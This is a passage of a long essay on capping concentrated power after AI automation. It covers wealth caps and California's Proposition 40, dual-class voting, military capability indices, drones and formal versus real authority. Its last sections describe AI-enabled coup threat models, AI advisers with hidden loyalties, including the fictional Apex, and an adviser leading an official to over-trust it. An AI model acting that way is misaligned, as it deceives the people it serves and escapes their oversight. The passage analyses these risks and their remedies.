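### Capital after automation

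L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, makes the case in the essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, which Scott Alexander summarizes in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. Today a person without money can get rich by working or by starting a company. If AI does all the labor, including the work of entrepreneurs, neither route is open any more. Everyone can consult equally good AI advisers, so everyone's savings earn about the same return, r. After t years, a person who began with wealth W has this share of the total:

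W × (1 + r)ᵗ ÷ (total wealth × (1 + r)ᵗ) = W ÷ total wealth

Someone who owned a millionth of everything when automation was complete would still own a millionth a century later, however rich the world had become. Rudolf also expects inequality to rise sharply just before automation is complete, for example because shares in AI companies soar, and that more unequal distribution would then freeze.

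Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel make a related argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. In the past, adding machines without adding workers to run them made each machine less valuable, which limited how much owners could gain by accumulating more. Machines that need no workers would remove that limit.

Alexander doubts that the distribution of wealth would freeze. Of his eight objections, the one he finds "pretty likely" is that governments step in. Voters who reject wealth taxes while entrepreneurs still drive growth may feel less generous towards plutocrats who never die and no longer work. To shrink large fortunes' share of the economy, a tax would only have to push their return below the economy's growth rate. If the economy grew 30% a year and fortunes grew 20% after tax, a fortune's share would halve in about nine years.

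Fast growth would also quickly make a fixed dollar limit useless. Alexander imagines returns of around 1,000-fold a year, which would turn $25,000 into $25 million in a year. Even at far lower rates, a permanent cap on wealth would have to be set as a share of total world wealth.

### What a state can take

Owning a data center means having a claim that a government's courts and police will enforce. The same government can tax the owner, take the building or tell the owner how to use it. Alexander thinks governments may well demand that AI systems put government orders above those of the companies that made them. The shareholders would then keep the income but lose command of the machines, so they would have less power than their wealth suggests.

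States differ a good deal in how much they take. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, models the share of AI's capital income that the public captures, and asks how productive AI must become to fund payments worth 11% of GDP, about the size of a basic income. If the public captures roughly 15%, AI must be about 5.6 times as productive on automatable tasks as earlier automation was. At 33%, the figure falls to 3.2. The model doesn't describe full automation, because it fixes the set of tasks that machines can do. How governments claim this income matters for a cap. Some mostly tax, while Singapore and Abu Dhabi also own assets and collect the returns.

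### How much is too much?

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns coined the term limitarianism for the view that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. She first set the limit at what a person needs for a fully flourishing life and treated anything above it as surplus. In her 2024 book *Limitarianism*, she suggests that states aim for a limit of roughly ten million pounds, dollars or euros per person.

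She measures personal net worth, which leaves out companies and states. She worries that rich people buy political influence, but a wealth line based on flourishing has no particular connection to the point where money becomes dangerous to others.

OpenAI once used a different measure, capping its investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, according to Astral Codex Ten. Any further profit went to a nonprofit. An investor who put in $1 billion could still have ended up with $100 billion.

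### Counting a billionaire's wealth

In 2026, campaigners in California made a detailed attempt to count large fortunes. Proposition 40, the Billionaire Tax Act, was a ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on the worldwide net worth of anyone who lived in the state on January 1, 2026 and had at least $1 billion at the end of the year. In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimate that 250 Californians together had $2.3 trillion in July 2026, about half the state's annual GDP. Saez advised the campaign without pay.

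At the end of 2025, about 65% of billionaires' wealth in California was in large holdings of public companies, which the owners must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anyone can multiply the number of shares by the price. The rest is mostly in private companies, for which there is no daily price. The California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws* sets out a formula for them:

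presumed value = (book value + 7.5 × average yearly profit) × share owned

Book value is what a company's accounts show it owning minus what it owes, and the profit is averaged over three years. The formula treats an average loss as zero, so it would value an AI company that spends more than it earns at only its book value, which may be a small fraction of what investors would pay. To address this, the drafters specified that a company could not be valued below the price implied by any sale of its shares in the previous two years. Either the taxpayer or the tax board could replace the formula's result with an appraisal, but only with clear and convincing evidence that the result was substantially wrong.

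Investors' valuations change too fast for a cap to rely on them. Boll and colleagues report that funding rounds valued Anthropic at $380 billion on February 12, 2026, and at $965 billion on May 28. Ignoring any dilution, a 1% stake rose from $3.8 billion to $9.7 billion in three and a half months, so its holder would have broken a $5 billion cap without acquiring anything.

A company near the limit could also wait until the two years had passed to raise money. Boll and colleagues found no sign that the proposed tax was deterring investors. California's share of American startup investment averaged 48% from 2006 to 2024 and reached 82% in the first half of 2026. But a few AI companies account for the surge, so the figure is weak evidence about other firms. A permanent cap would also give companies a much stronger motive to delay raising money than a single 5% tax.

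Appraisals would not settle the matter either. The valuation firm Stout says the rules conflicted. They required an appraiser to find the price a willing buyer would pay, but barred valuing part of a company at less than its proportional share of the whole, although buyers often pay less for a minority stake. The tax board could also fine appraisers up to 4% of the tax their clients underpaid. Stout reports early signs that some national firms would refuse the work.

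Even a quoted price is reliable only for small sales. Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia together had $948 billion in July 2026. The tax would have cost them about $47 billion over five years. A personal cap of $100 billion would have made them sell about $550 billion of assets, mostly shares in three companies. The sales would lower prices, reducing the measured wealth of the sellers and everyone else who held the same shares. Regulators could not know how much each person had to sell until the selling was under way.

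Paper wealth overstates what its owner could quickly spend. Boll and colleagues calculate that from 2019 to 2025 the four men's wealth grew by $723 billion, but they cashed in only $11.8 billion of gains.

Over the same years they gave away more than that, donating $17.4 billion of shares to foundations and donor-advised funds. Such gifts reduce the donor's net worth, but the donor may still sit on the foundation's board and choose what it pays for. Similarly, the person who set up a private trust may no longer own its assets but may have chosen who manages them.

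California's proposed wealth tax counted trusts whose assets tax law already treats as the giver's own, recent transfers to most other trusts, and property that the owner had given away or sold for less than it was worth after October 15, 2025. These rules did not cover trusts exempt from federal income tax. Writing for the Tax Foundation, which opposed the measure, Walczak argues in *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent* that the wording could sweep in a whole trust if someone added anything to it in 2026. A cut-off date is workable for a one-time tax, but regulators enforcing a permanent cap would have to trace every large gift indefinitely and decide who controls it now.

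### Votes without shares

Many technology companies have two classes of shares, one of which carries more votes. Suppose a founder has 10% of a company's equity in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else has shares with one vote:

10 × 10 ÷ (10 × 10 + 90 × 1) = 100 ÷ 190 ≈ 53%

The founder owns a tenth of the company and wins every ordinary vote. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, holding a majority of the votes requires about 9.1% of the equity. With twenty votes per founder share, it requires about 4.8%.

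Walczak lists the holdings of several founders as of January 2026:

| Founder | Company | Share of equity | Share of votes | Value of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Xu | DoorDash | 2.6% | 57.6% | $2.4 billion |
| David Baszucki | Roblox | 8.2% | 60.9% | $4.8 billion |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 13.6% | 61.0% | $215 billion |
| Sergey Brin | Alphabet (Google) | 5.8% | 25.2% | $234 billion |
| Larry Page | Alphabet (Google) | 5.4% | 27.1% | $218 billion |
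| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 3.8% | 3.8% | $170 billion |

If wealth measures power, Huang is about 70 times as powerful as Xu. But Xu can outvote all the other shareholders of a company worth around $90 billion, while Huang lacks a majority of the votes at his company, which is worth about $4.5 trillion. Brin is the richest person in the table, yet he needs the support of Page or other shareholders to win a vote.

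Zuckerberg's case shows how little a wealth cap might limit control. The percentages of Meta's equity and votes he holds are almost exactly what ten votes per share would produce. If he sold 30% of his shares and the buyers got one vote for each, he would have about 9.5% of the equity and still about 51% of the votes. A $150 billion cap would have cost him about $65 billion of his stake and left him in control of Meta.

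The Californian drafters tried to count votes in private companies by presuming that a person's share of ownership was at least as large as their share of the votes. A founder with 10% of the equity and 53% of the votes in a private company worth $5 billion by the formula would have had a presumed stake of $2.65 billion rather than $500 million.

Critics feared that the clause would also cover founders of public companies, whose special shares don't trade. Walczak calculated that Xu would owe $2.62 billion on a stake worth $2.41 billion, but thought Xu would almost certainly win an appeal. Fox (2026), in *Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Dual-Share Racket*, warned that several prominent billionaires might pay far more than 5%. Four of the tax's academic supporters, including Saez, called this a misreading in a memo that TaxProf Blog's *Expert Report on Valuation of Controlling Shares of Publicly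 Traded Companies* (2026) summarizes. Stout thought the wording was unclear but saw a strong case for using the market price when the special shares pay the same dividends as ordinary shares and convert freely into them.

Counting votes as equity would improve a cap on power, although it is the wrong way to work out what somebody owns. It would value Zuckerberg's hold on Meta at nearly $1 trillion instead of $215 billion. The measure still wouldn't be exact, because control doesn't rise in proportion to votes, a problem that voting-power indices try to solve.

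### How reported wealth responds

People who face a wealth tax tend to report less wealth. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart et al., 2022) compared Swiss cantons, which set their own wealth-tax rates, and found that when a canton cut its rate by one percentage point, reported wealth rose by at least 43% within six years. Tax records from two cantons with different reforms suggested that people moving in explained about a quarter of the rise and higher house prices about a fifth. Extra saving could not explain much of the rest, so the researchers suspected that people had been hiding wealth before the cut.

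David Seim (2017), in *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes: Evidence from Sweden*, found a much smaller effect. He measured how many taxpayers reported wealth just below the threshold where the tax began. His estimates imply that a one-percentage-point tax reduces taxable wealth by well under 1%. This method captures only the behavior of people near the threshold and misses anyone who leaves the country. The two results probably also differ because of how much the authorities can check for themselves.

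Neither estimate applies easily to a cap. A cap takes every dollar above the line, while a wealth tax takes only a few percent, so people near the line would have far more reason to hide assets, split them among relatives or move abroad.

Moving is the easiest response to observe. Boll and colleagues cite work by Moretti and Wilson, who found that a state's estate tax reduces the number of the 400 richest Americans who die there by 35%. The average rate for billionaires was 8.25%, so Boll and colleagues extrapolate that a 5% tax announced well in advance could shrink a state's tax base by about 21%. The estate tax is a rough guide, since retired people can move more easily than founders who still run their companies.

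The Californian drafters tried to prevent this by fixing residence on a date only weeks after they published the final text. Boll and colleagues assumed that the state would lose 10% to all forms of avoidance and forecast revenue of $104 billion. CBS News reported a Stanford estimate of about $30 billion, based partly on departures that had removed $540 billion from the state's billionaire wealth. Much of the disagreement was about where a few people lived. If Page and three others had left in time, Boll and colleagues' forecast would have dropped to $89 billion, mostly because of Page. A cap in only one country would also be vulnerable to a few people leaving.

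### What the vote showed about money

Californians rejected Proposition 40, a proposed tax on billionaires, in November 2026. CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026) put the November 9 count at 52.8% to 47.2%. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* later reported that voters had also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bars the state from taxing people's financial assets in future. Only another ballot measure can undo Proposition 42.

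The campaign tested whether wealth can resist a state. Brin gave $102 million to the committee opposing the tax. That committee raised more than $333 million, while supporters raised $33.5 million. A 5% tax on Brin's Alphabet stake would have come to about $11.7 billion, so he spent less than 1% of what he stood to lose.

Nobody can say how much the money mattered, because Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed the tax, and Dahl's measure of power would require knowing how the vote would have gone without the spending. A wealth cap of $1 billion would still have allowed the $102 million donation. Under Robeyns's limit of ten million, nobody could have made it, and matching the committee's total would have taken more than thirty people giving up everything they had. Drafters who worry about money in politics would need a limit in the tens of millions, while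 those who worry only about individuals commanding huge numbers of AI workers could set it far higher.

### Governments and net worth

Suppose AI companies earn $900 billion a year in each of two similar countries. One government owns a third of the companies and collects $300 billion in dividends. The other owns nothing and collects $300 billion in tax. Both get the same income from AI, but only the first has an asset that an accountant would list. A state can't sell its right to tax, so that right has no price. The US government's own accounts show liabilities tens of trillions of dollars larger than its assets, so no cap on net worth would treat it as powerful.

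Counting the value of future taxes as government wealth would not fix this. A government can change its tax rates, so that value would depend on how much tax its citizens and companies would tolerate, which is close to the leverage a cap is meant to measure. The people who direct a state's power also don't own it, so a president with little personal wealth would pass a wealth test.

A wealth cap would catch private actors who could buy chips or companies or fund political campaigns, as long as regulators could value what they own. It would miss a founder who holds a majority of the votes with a tenth of the shares, and would miss governments almost entirely. A cap that applied only to people and companies could increase state power, because owners over the limit would have to sell shares, and government funds like Abu Dhabi's would be among the few buyers rich enough to buy them.

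## Can military strength be reduced to a number?

Armed force looks like the most direct target for a cap, because a president with no fortune can still command an army, and an army can take anything counted under a wealth cap. Soldiers can occupy a data center, cut off its electricity, seize a company's shares or close a parliament. Often a credible threat to do so is enough.

States have accepted treaties that limited the number of warships or nuclear warheads, but each treaty covered only a few types of weapon. A cap on military power as a whole needs one number for everything an armed force can do. Political scientists have looked for such a number since the 1960s, to compare states across two centuries of wars.

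### The composite index

The best-known result is the Composite Index of National Capability, which the political scientist J. David Singer devised for the Correlates of War project, a long-running effort to collect data on wars. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers the years from 1816 to 2022. The index has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Researchers calculate a state's share of the world total for each component and then average the six shares:

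composite score = (sum of the six shares) ÷ 6

A state would score 1 if it had all the world's people, soldiers, steel, energy use and military spending. The highest score on record is that of the United States in 1945, according to *cow_nmc*, the documentation for peacesciencer, a data package that conflict researchers use.

Only two of the index's six components are military. The other four stand for the ability to raise and equip a mass army, which mattered most in the age of steel and conscription. In 2007 the index put China first with 0.199, the United States second with 0.142 and India third with 0.073. China would have exceeded a 15% cap on the composite score and the United States would not, although the United States spent far more on its armed forces than any other country. Military spending accounts for only a sixth of the score. China had about a fifth of the world's people and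 made over a third of its steel, and steel alone contributed about 0.06 of its 0.199 score.

Averaging also lets one wrong figure greatly distort a state's score. Correlates of War once listed Russia's military personnel for 2000 as 15.2 million instead of 1.004 million. This typing mistake raised Russia's composite score from 0.05 to 0.11, which would have put it over a 10% cap. The project warns that the quality of its data varies greatly between states and years.

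### Subtracting what a state spends on itself

Michael Beckley, a political scientist, argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that the composite index and GDP both count a country's gross resources and ignore what it has to spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. A poor, populous country may use up most of its output that way. Nineteenth-century China lost wars to Britain despite having a much larger economy.

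Beckley wants to count net resources, and as a rough measure he multiplies GDP by GDP per head:

GDP × (GDP ÷ population) = GDP² ÷ population

If two countries have the same GDP but one has five times as many people, the more populous country gets a fifth of the other's score.

Which of the two strongest states ranks first depends on the measure. The table uses rough 2024 GDP figures of $29 trillion for the United States and, for China, $19 trillion at market exchange rates or $38 trillion after adjusting for its lower prices.

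| Measure | Who is ahead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Composite index (2007) | China | 1.4 to 1 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | United States | 1.5 to 1 |
| GDP adjusted for prices | China | 1.3 to 1 |
| Beckley's measure at market exchange rates | United States | about 10 to 1 |
| Beckley's measure adjusted for prices | United States | about 2.4 to 1 |

Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, use another measure of capabilities and find that China overtakes the United States before 2060 in 26 scenarios, most often in the early 2040s. On the composite index, China had already done so by 2007.

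Even measures built on the same idea can disagree. The online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes "surplus domestic product", which Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020, as GDP minus the minimum a country needs to keep its people alive. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of $10 trillion, one has a billion people and the other 200 million, and subsistence costs $1,000 a head. Their surpluses are close, at $9 trillion and $9.8 trillion, but by Beckley's measure the less populous country is five times as powerful.

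Nobody designed these measures as limits, and if a cap used Beckley's, a state over the cap could get back under it by annexing a poor neighbor. Suppose a state with a GDP of $10 trillion and 200 million people conquered a region with a GDP of $1 trillion and another 200 million people. Its GDP would rise by a tenth and its population would double, so its score would fall by about 40%.

### Do the measures predict who wins?

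Beckley tested his measure on long rivalries between great powers and on two centuries of wars and smaller disputes. He found that it identified the winner more often than GDP or the composite index did. His formula has no adjustable weights, so he can't have fitted it closely to past wars, which is a point in its favor.

The standard measure of two states' relative military power is the capability ratio, which compares their scores on the composite index. Kenkel and Carroll (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found it "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Part of the reason may be that most such disputes end in stalemate, and it is harder to predict whether either side will win than which side would win if one did.

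Kenkel and Carroll then built a better predictor by training machine-learning models to relate the separate components of the index, for both states, to past results. They measure a state's strength against a given opponent as the probability that it would win a dispute with that opponent. The raw figures evidently contain more information than the index, so some of the index's failure comes from weighting the components equally.

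This probability is the closest measure in the literature to Dahl's idea of power, because it describes a relation between two actors. This also makes it awkward to cap. A state would have a different score against every other state, and its government could not easily work out which soldiers or steelworks to give up to lower a score. The models were also trained on disputes in which AI played no part.

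Records of fighting may miss leverage when one side has a great deal of it. *The Balance of Power and War* uses composite scores from 1816 to 2014 and finds that stronger states start slightly more armed confrontations. It estimates that a state with ten times another's score has about 21% higher odds of starting one in a given year, though the chance is very small to begin with. But when the chapter counts each pair of states once instead of twice, unequal pairs fight less than equal ones. The author does not know why. One possible explanation is that weak states give in before any confrontation begins, in which case the most unequal relationships would not show up in the data.

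The chapter also reports that measures of power correlate strongly, so researchers rarely need to worry about which one they choose. That is reasonable for a study of nearly 200 countries, where any sensible measure ranks India above Iceland. But the drafters of a cap care about the few most powerful states, and the measures differ on which of them ranks first.

### Drones

AI would make the existing measures worse. The composite index counts people under arms, which Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026) defines as troops under the national government's command, intended for use against foreign adversaries and ready for combat on January 1 of each year. A state that replaced half its soldiers with autonomous machines would see its score fall, however strong the machines made it. Because troops are counted on a single day, a government near the cap would also have an incentive to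 send its reservists home before that date.

Drones are hard to count because they are small, cheap and numerous. Ukraine built well over a million in 2024, many of them for a few hundred dollars each and largely from commercial parts. Inspectors can count aircraft carriers in satellite photographs, but drones fit into crates, and their motors, batteries and cameras come from the same factories that supply hobbyists and film crews.

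How likely would inspectors be to find a hidden stockpile? Aarne and Petrie give the arithmetic for a different problem, random checks on newly made security chips. If inspectors check each item with probability p and there are n bad items, they find at least one with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Checking one chip in a thousand would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised chips 63% of the time. For drones, the chance of detection depends on the number of hiding places, because a search of a warehouse finds everything in it. If inspectors can search 100 of a country's 10,000 warehouses at random, they have an 18% chance of finding any of 100,000 illegal drones hidden in 20 warehouses, and an 87% chance if the drones are spread across 200. A careful government would therefore use a few large warehouses, and inspectors would have to rely on intelligence or factory records.

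A count would also treat very unequal drones as equal. Regulators could weight each type by payload and range, much as export officials weight chips by speed. But a drone's value increasingly depends on its software, which the owner can replace overnight without changing anything an inspector could see.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations have no obvious unit of measurement. A program can be copied freely, so 1,000 copies are no stronger than one. A method of entry can lose its value once the target repairs the flaw it exploits, and one that works against one country's power grid may be useless against another's. Inspecting a state's collection would destroy its value, because rivals who received the inspectors' report could fix every weakness it listed.

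The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how good AI models are at hacking by setting them exercises of graded difficulty. The results help testers compare models and track progress, but they are a weak guide to the power of the states that use the models. A score describes one model in a test environment. It leaves out how many copies a state can run, how well the state knows its targets and how well it defends itself.

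If AI agents come to do most of this work, a state's offensive strength will depend largely on its AI labor, meaning the number and quality of the agents it can assign. Limits on compute, or on the chip-hours an actor uses for its own purposes, would restrict that labor, and inspectors could enforce them without asking anyone to reveal a secret weakness. The limits would not affect a state that had already done the work and stored the results.

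### Freezing armed forces at their present size

Aarne and Petrie's proposal to hold armed forces at roughly their present size needs no common scale. Each state would be compared with its own past, so nobody would have to decide how many tanks equal a submarine. The proposal is in effect an absolute ceiling, set at a different level for each state.

A freeze of this kind would preserve the present inequality between states. Aarne and Petrie intend this, because they want to stop AI from upsetting the existing balance. They don't mention that a freeze could also help limit concentrated power. Companies today usually have no armed force, so a freeze that covered them would forbid them to build one.

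A simple model shows how much depends on the freeze's assumption that military gains from AI require new hardware. Frederick Lanchester, an engineer writing during the First World War, supposed that each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemy weapons still firing. It follows that:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. A force half the size of its opponent therefore needs weapons four times as effective to match it, which is a reason to limit numbers. But if two states freeze their fleets at 10,000 drones each, and better software then makes one state's drones four times as effective, its fleet becomes a match for 20,000 of the other's. In a fight to the finish, it would destroy all 10,000 opposing drones and lose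 about 1,300. Real battles rarely follow the law closely, but in any plausible model, quality can still decide the result when numbers are frozen.

Drafters would also have to decide whether to count civilian drones, which Aarne and Petrie fear a state could quickly convert to military use. Counting them would treat a parcel company's fleet as military strength, but excluding them would give governments a reason to subsidize delivery fleets that they could later convert.

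One possible remedy is to also equip drones with the security processors that Aarne and Petrie propose for AI chips. A processor could in principle confirm that a drone was civilian, or lock it if someone used it for war. Aarne and Petrie call this speculative. The chip would have difficulty detecting whether it was controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Designers would also have to make it hard for owners to swap the processor for an unrestricted one during a war.

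Another option is to limit what weapons can do instead of how many there are. States could promise not to build technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, such as highly advanced missile defenses, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Aarne and Petrie note that a treaty once restricted missile defense. They also suggest that drones running on advanced AI models might be trained to refuse offensive missions, though they rank this among the most speculative ideas in their report. "Defensive" is hard to define, because a state under attack may want to strike missile sites on the attacker's territory. Such promises also don't cover unforeseen inventions, and checking for those could mean monitoring a country's entire research effort.

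Timing matters for both kinds of agreement. Leading states would much rather promise not to threaten anyone than give up an advantage. Lagging states are most likely to get a freeze while they still have the economic and military strength to bargain for one.

### Weapons, spending or war games

Whatever level drafters chose, they would still need a unit. They could count weapons, money or expected results.

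Inspectors can largely verify a count of weapons that are big and slow to build, such as submarines, bombers and missile silos. The count is a fairly good measure of leverage between states that fight mainly with these weapons, but a worse one as strength shifts to drones and software.

Spending covers everything a state pays for, including programmers, but in practice the figures are poor. A commenter on Duck of Minerva, a blog by scholars of international relations, warns that military spending data are not comparable between countries or even within one country over time. Governments have reasons to lie about their spending, and may exaggerate it in some years and conceal it in others. Auditors with access to the books could get better figures, but a government could move military work into the budget of a space agency or a coast guard. Spending is also a poor measure of leverage when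 weapons are cheap. A million drones at $500 each cost $500 million, or half a percent of a $100 billion defense budget, so they would barely count toward a spending cap.

The expected result of a war is the measure closest to leverage, because it reflects weapons, software, geography and skill together. A cap based on it would have to be something like a rule that no actor may be likely to defeat all the others combined. A rule that no actor may be likely to defeat any other would not work, because every great power would beat every microstate. Analysts could estimate an actor's chances with war games, in which people or computers play out a conflict many times.

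Win rate in war games fails as a unit because it can't be reliably verified. The result depends on which scenarios the referees choose. Suppose a state wins 90% of games near its own borders and 30% of games overseas. It wins 60% overall if the two kinds count equally, but 78% if four fifths of the games are near home. Under a 70% limit, the mix of scenarios would decide whether the state had to disarm. The referees would also need each side's real plans and software, which no general would hand over, and a state near the limit would have a strong reason to play badly. Inspectors can count submarines without relying on the navy's good faith, but a war game measures strength only if both sides try to win.

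## Would limiting formal authority limit real control?

Constitutions, laws and company charters record who holds formal authority, the recognized right to decide. Anyone can look up who commands a country's army, for example, without running a war game.

Limits on formal authority are old and common. The US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Germany gives no state more than six votes in the upper house of parliament, although its largest state has over 25 times as many people as its smallest. American antitrust law prohibits one person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors. Enforcing these limits does not require chip conversions, satellite images or appraisers. Breaches are also easy to see. If a president stays on after the term ends, the whole country knows it, and opponents know when to start resisting.

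But an actor can obey such a rule and keep its power. Russia's constitution used to bar presidents from serving more than two terms in a row. Vladimir Putin left the presidency on schedule in 2008, became prime minister under his chosen successor, Dmitry Medvedev, and returned as president in 2012. Most observers thought he had been in charge all along, but checking his terms against the limit would have revealed no violation.

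### Votes and voting power

Votes are the easiest part of formal authority to quantify, so drafters might try to cap one actor's share of them. But an actor's share of the votes can differ greatly from its share of the power to decide.

Suppose shareholders A, B and C hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures each voter's power by listing every winning combination and counting the voters who could defeat the motion by switching sides:

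| Winning combination | Votes | Who could defeat it by switching |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

B and C together have only 50 votes and lose. The last column has five entries, and a voter's index is its share of them:

A = 3/5, B = 1/5, C = 1/5

B has 49 times as many votes as C but the same power. The index can also change sharply when the votes change only slightly. If a 49% cap made A sell one share to C, the votes would be 49, 49 and 2. Any two shareholders could then pass a motion, so each would have an index of 1/3.

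From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community that could never change a result (Felsenthal and Machover 2003, *A Priori Voting Power*). France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote would have mattered only if the other countries had cast exactly 11 votes for a proposal, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes.

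Luxembourg still had some influence, according to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018). Twelve votes were enough only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. In other weighted votes, at least four of the six countries also had to agree, so Luxembourg could be the fourth after France, Germany and Italy. It also worked closely with Belgium and the Netherlands. In 1966 its prime minister, Pierre Werner, proposed the compromise that gave every member an informal veto where its vital interests were at stake. A cap based on votes would have credited Luxembourg with 6% of the power, and a cap based on the index would have credited it with none.

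The Banzhaf index can compare voters only under a single voting rule. To compare different rules, Felsenthal and Machover recommend a measure that Lionel Penrose published in 1946, the probability that a voter decides the outcome if everyone votes at random. The table applies it to a company with 100 votes in which a motion needs 51.

| Votes of the holder in question | Everyone else's votes | Chance that this holder decides |
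|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 people with one each | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 80 people with one each | about 97% |
| 10 | 90 people with one each | about 70% |
| 20 | 4 people with 20 each | 37.5% |

Under a 20% cap on votes, someone with the full 20% might decide nearly all motions or little more than a third of them, depending on who holds the other 80%.

Real voters don't toss coins. They persuade one another and form alliances. Penrose's measure deliberately leaves this out, because it captures only the influence a voter gets from the rules. That suits a permanent cap, since its drafters can't know who will agree with whom in fifty years. But an alliance's power can differ from the sum of its members' powers. In the 1958 Council, France and Germany each had a voting power of 5/16 and Belgium had 3/16, which add up to 13/16. If the three had agreed always to vote together, their joint power would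 have been 12/16. Inspectors therefore could not measure the power of an actor that controls several seats by adding up the power of each seat. They would have to find out who votes together and calculate again, which they could not do if the pact were secret.

### Who has the information?

Even a correct measure of voting power describes only formal authority, the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish this right from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who has the information.

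In their model, an official has the formal right to choose among several projects and a subordinate can advise. Each may study the options. The official works out which is best with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Some of the options are disastrous, so an official who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick one blindly. An informed official chooses for herself. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favorite, and she approves it because their interests are close enough to make it better than nothing. So:

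probability that the subordinate really decides = (1 − E) × e

Suppose a minister signs every decision but has time to master one file in ten, while an AI adviser masters 95% of all files. In practice, the adviser then decides about 86% of the questions (0.9 × 0.95).

A better adviser also gives the official less reason to check. Let B be the value to her of the best project, and α the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favorite. Her gain from mastering a file is:

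B × (1 − α × e)

If α is 0.9, she gains 0.73B from doing her own reading when her adviser masters 30% of the files and 0.145B when the adviser masters 95%, so she has about a fifth as much reason to do it. Reading less is sensible as long as she is right about α, but an adviser with a hidden agenda would make sure that she overestimated it.

Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that affect subordinates' real authority. AI could increase both, because a ministry full of fast agents would send its minister more questions and need quicker answers. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI, and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still give final approval.

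The adviser's real authority may belong to someone outside the ministry. If one company trains the advisers to ten ministries, it can influence decisions in all ten without holding an office or a vote in any of them. Hadshar's fictional company Apex, whose advisers secretly favor it, would comply with any limit on formal authority.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) analyzes how a small group could use AI to seize power, focusing on AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties and exclusive access to powerful systems.

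A head of state could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse to join a coup, with AI systems that obey only him. His formal authority would stay the same, since he was already commander-in-chief. A limit on formal authority would constrain him only if it also covered whom the AI systems obey.

Hidden loyalties would be harder to catch. An AI system could do its job normally while secretly serving whoever trained it. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems that do AI research could pass such loyalties on to their successors. A developer could gain control of another country's army this way without any formal right to command it, and a cap on formal authority would not cover that control.

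The limit would do slightly better with exclusive access, where only a few people in a company or government can use the best systems for planning, weapons design or cyberattacks. A cap that covered only offices and votes would miss this too, but permission to use a system is a recognized right, so drafters could count it as well. They would need honestly kept access logs, much like those in Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme.

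Nobody has yet carried out a coup this way. Davidson and colleagues suggest remedies that include auditing models for hidden loyalties, sharing the strongest systems among several groups, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers, none of which involves counting offices or votes.

AI might also make formal limits stronger. Human officials sometimes carry out illegal orders because they fear for their jobs, and an AI system has no job to lose. Davidson and colleagues want developers to design and enforce rules against misuse. If AI systems reliably refused any order that exceeded a leader's legal powers, the limits on those powers would bind leaders more tightly than they do now. Outsiders would need to verify that the systems behaved this way.

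### The OpenAI board in November 2023

The best-known recent failure of formal authority at an AI company happened at OpenAI in November 2023 and took less than a week. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its six-member board could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had reportedly invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On November 17, four directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board.

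By November 20, Microsoft had offered Altman a job and was ready to hire staff who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. On the night of November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

The directors had enough votes to replace the chief executive but could not make the staff work for a new one. An inspector who measured only formal authority would have found that the board had complete control over who ran the company, both on the day it dismissed Altman and on the day it gave in.

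One case shows that a body can have formal authority without real control, but not how often this happens. Boards dismiss chief executives every year without a revolt, but OpenAI's board gave little explanation and faced a rich partner willing to hire all the staff. Its formal authority still gave it some bargaining power, since Altman accepted an investigation into the events and did not rejoin the board until March 2024.

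The outcome also depended on people who could refuse to work. If AI agents had been doing most of the work of those 770 employees, the letter would have been a much weaker threat. The board's formal authority might then have given it full control, if the agents followed its instructions, or none, if they followed Altman's.

### Spreading the votes

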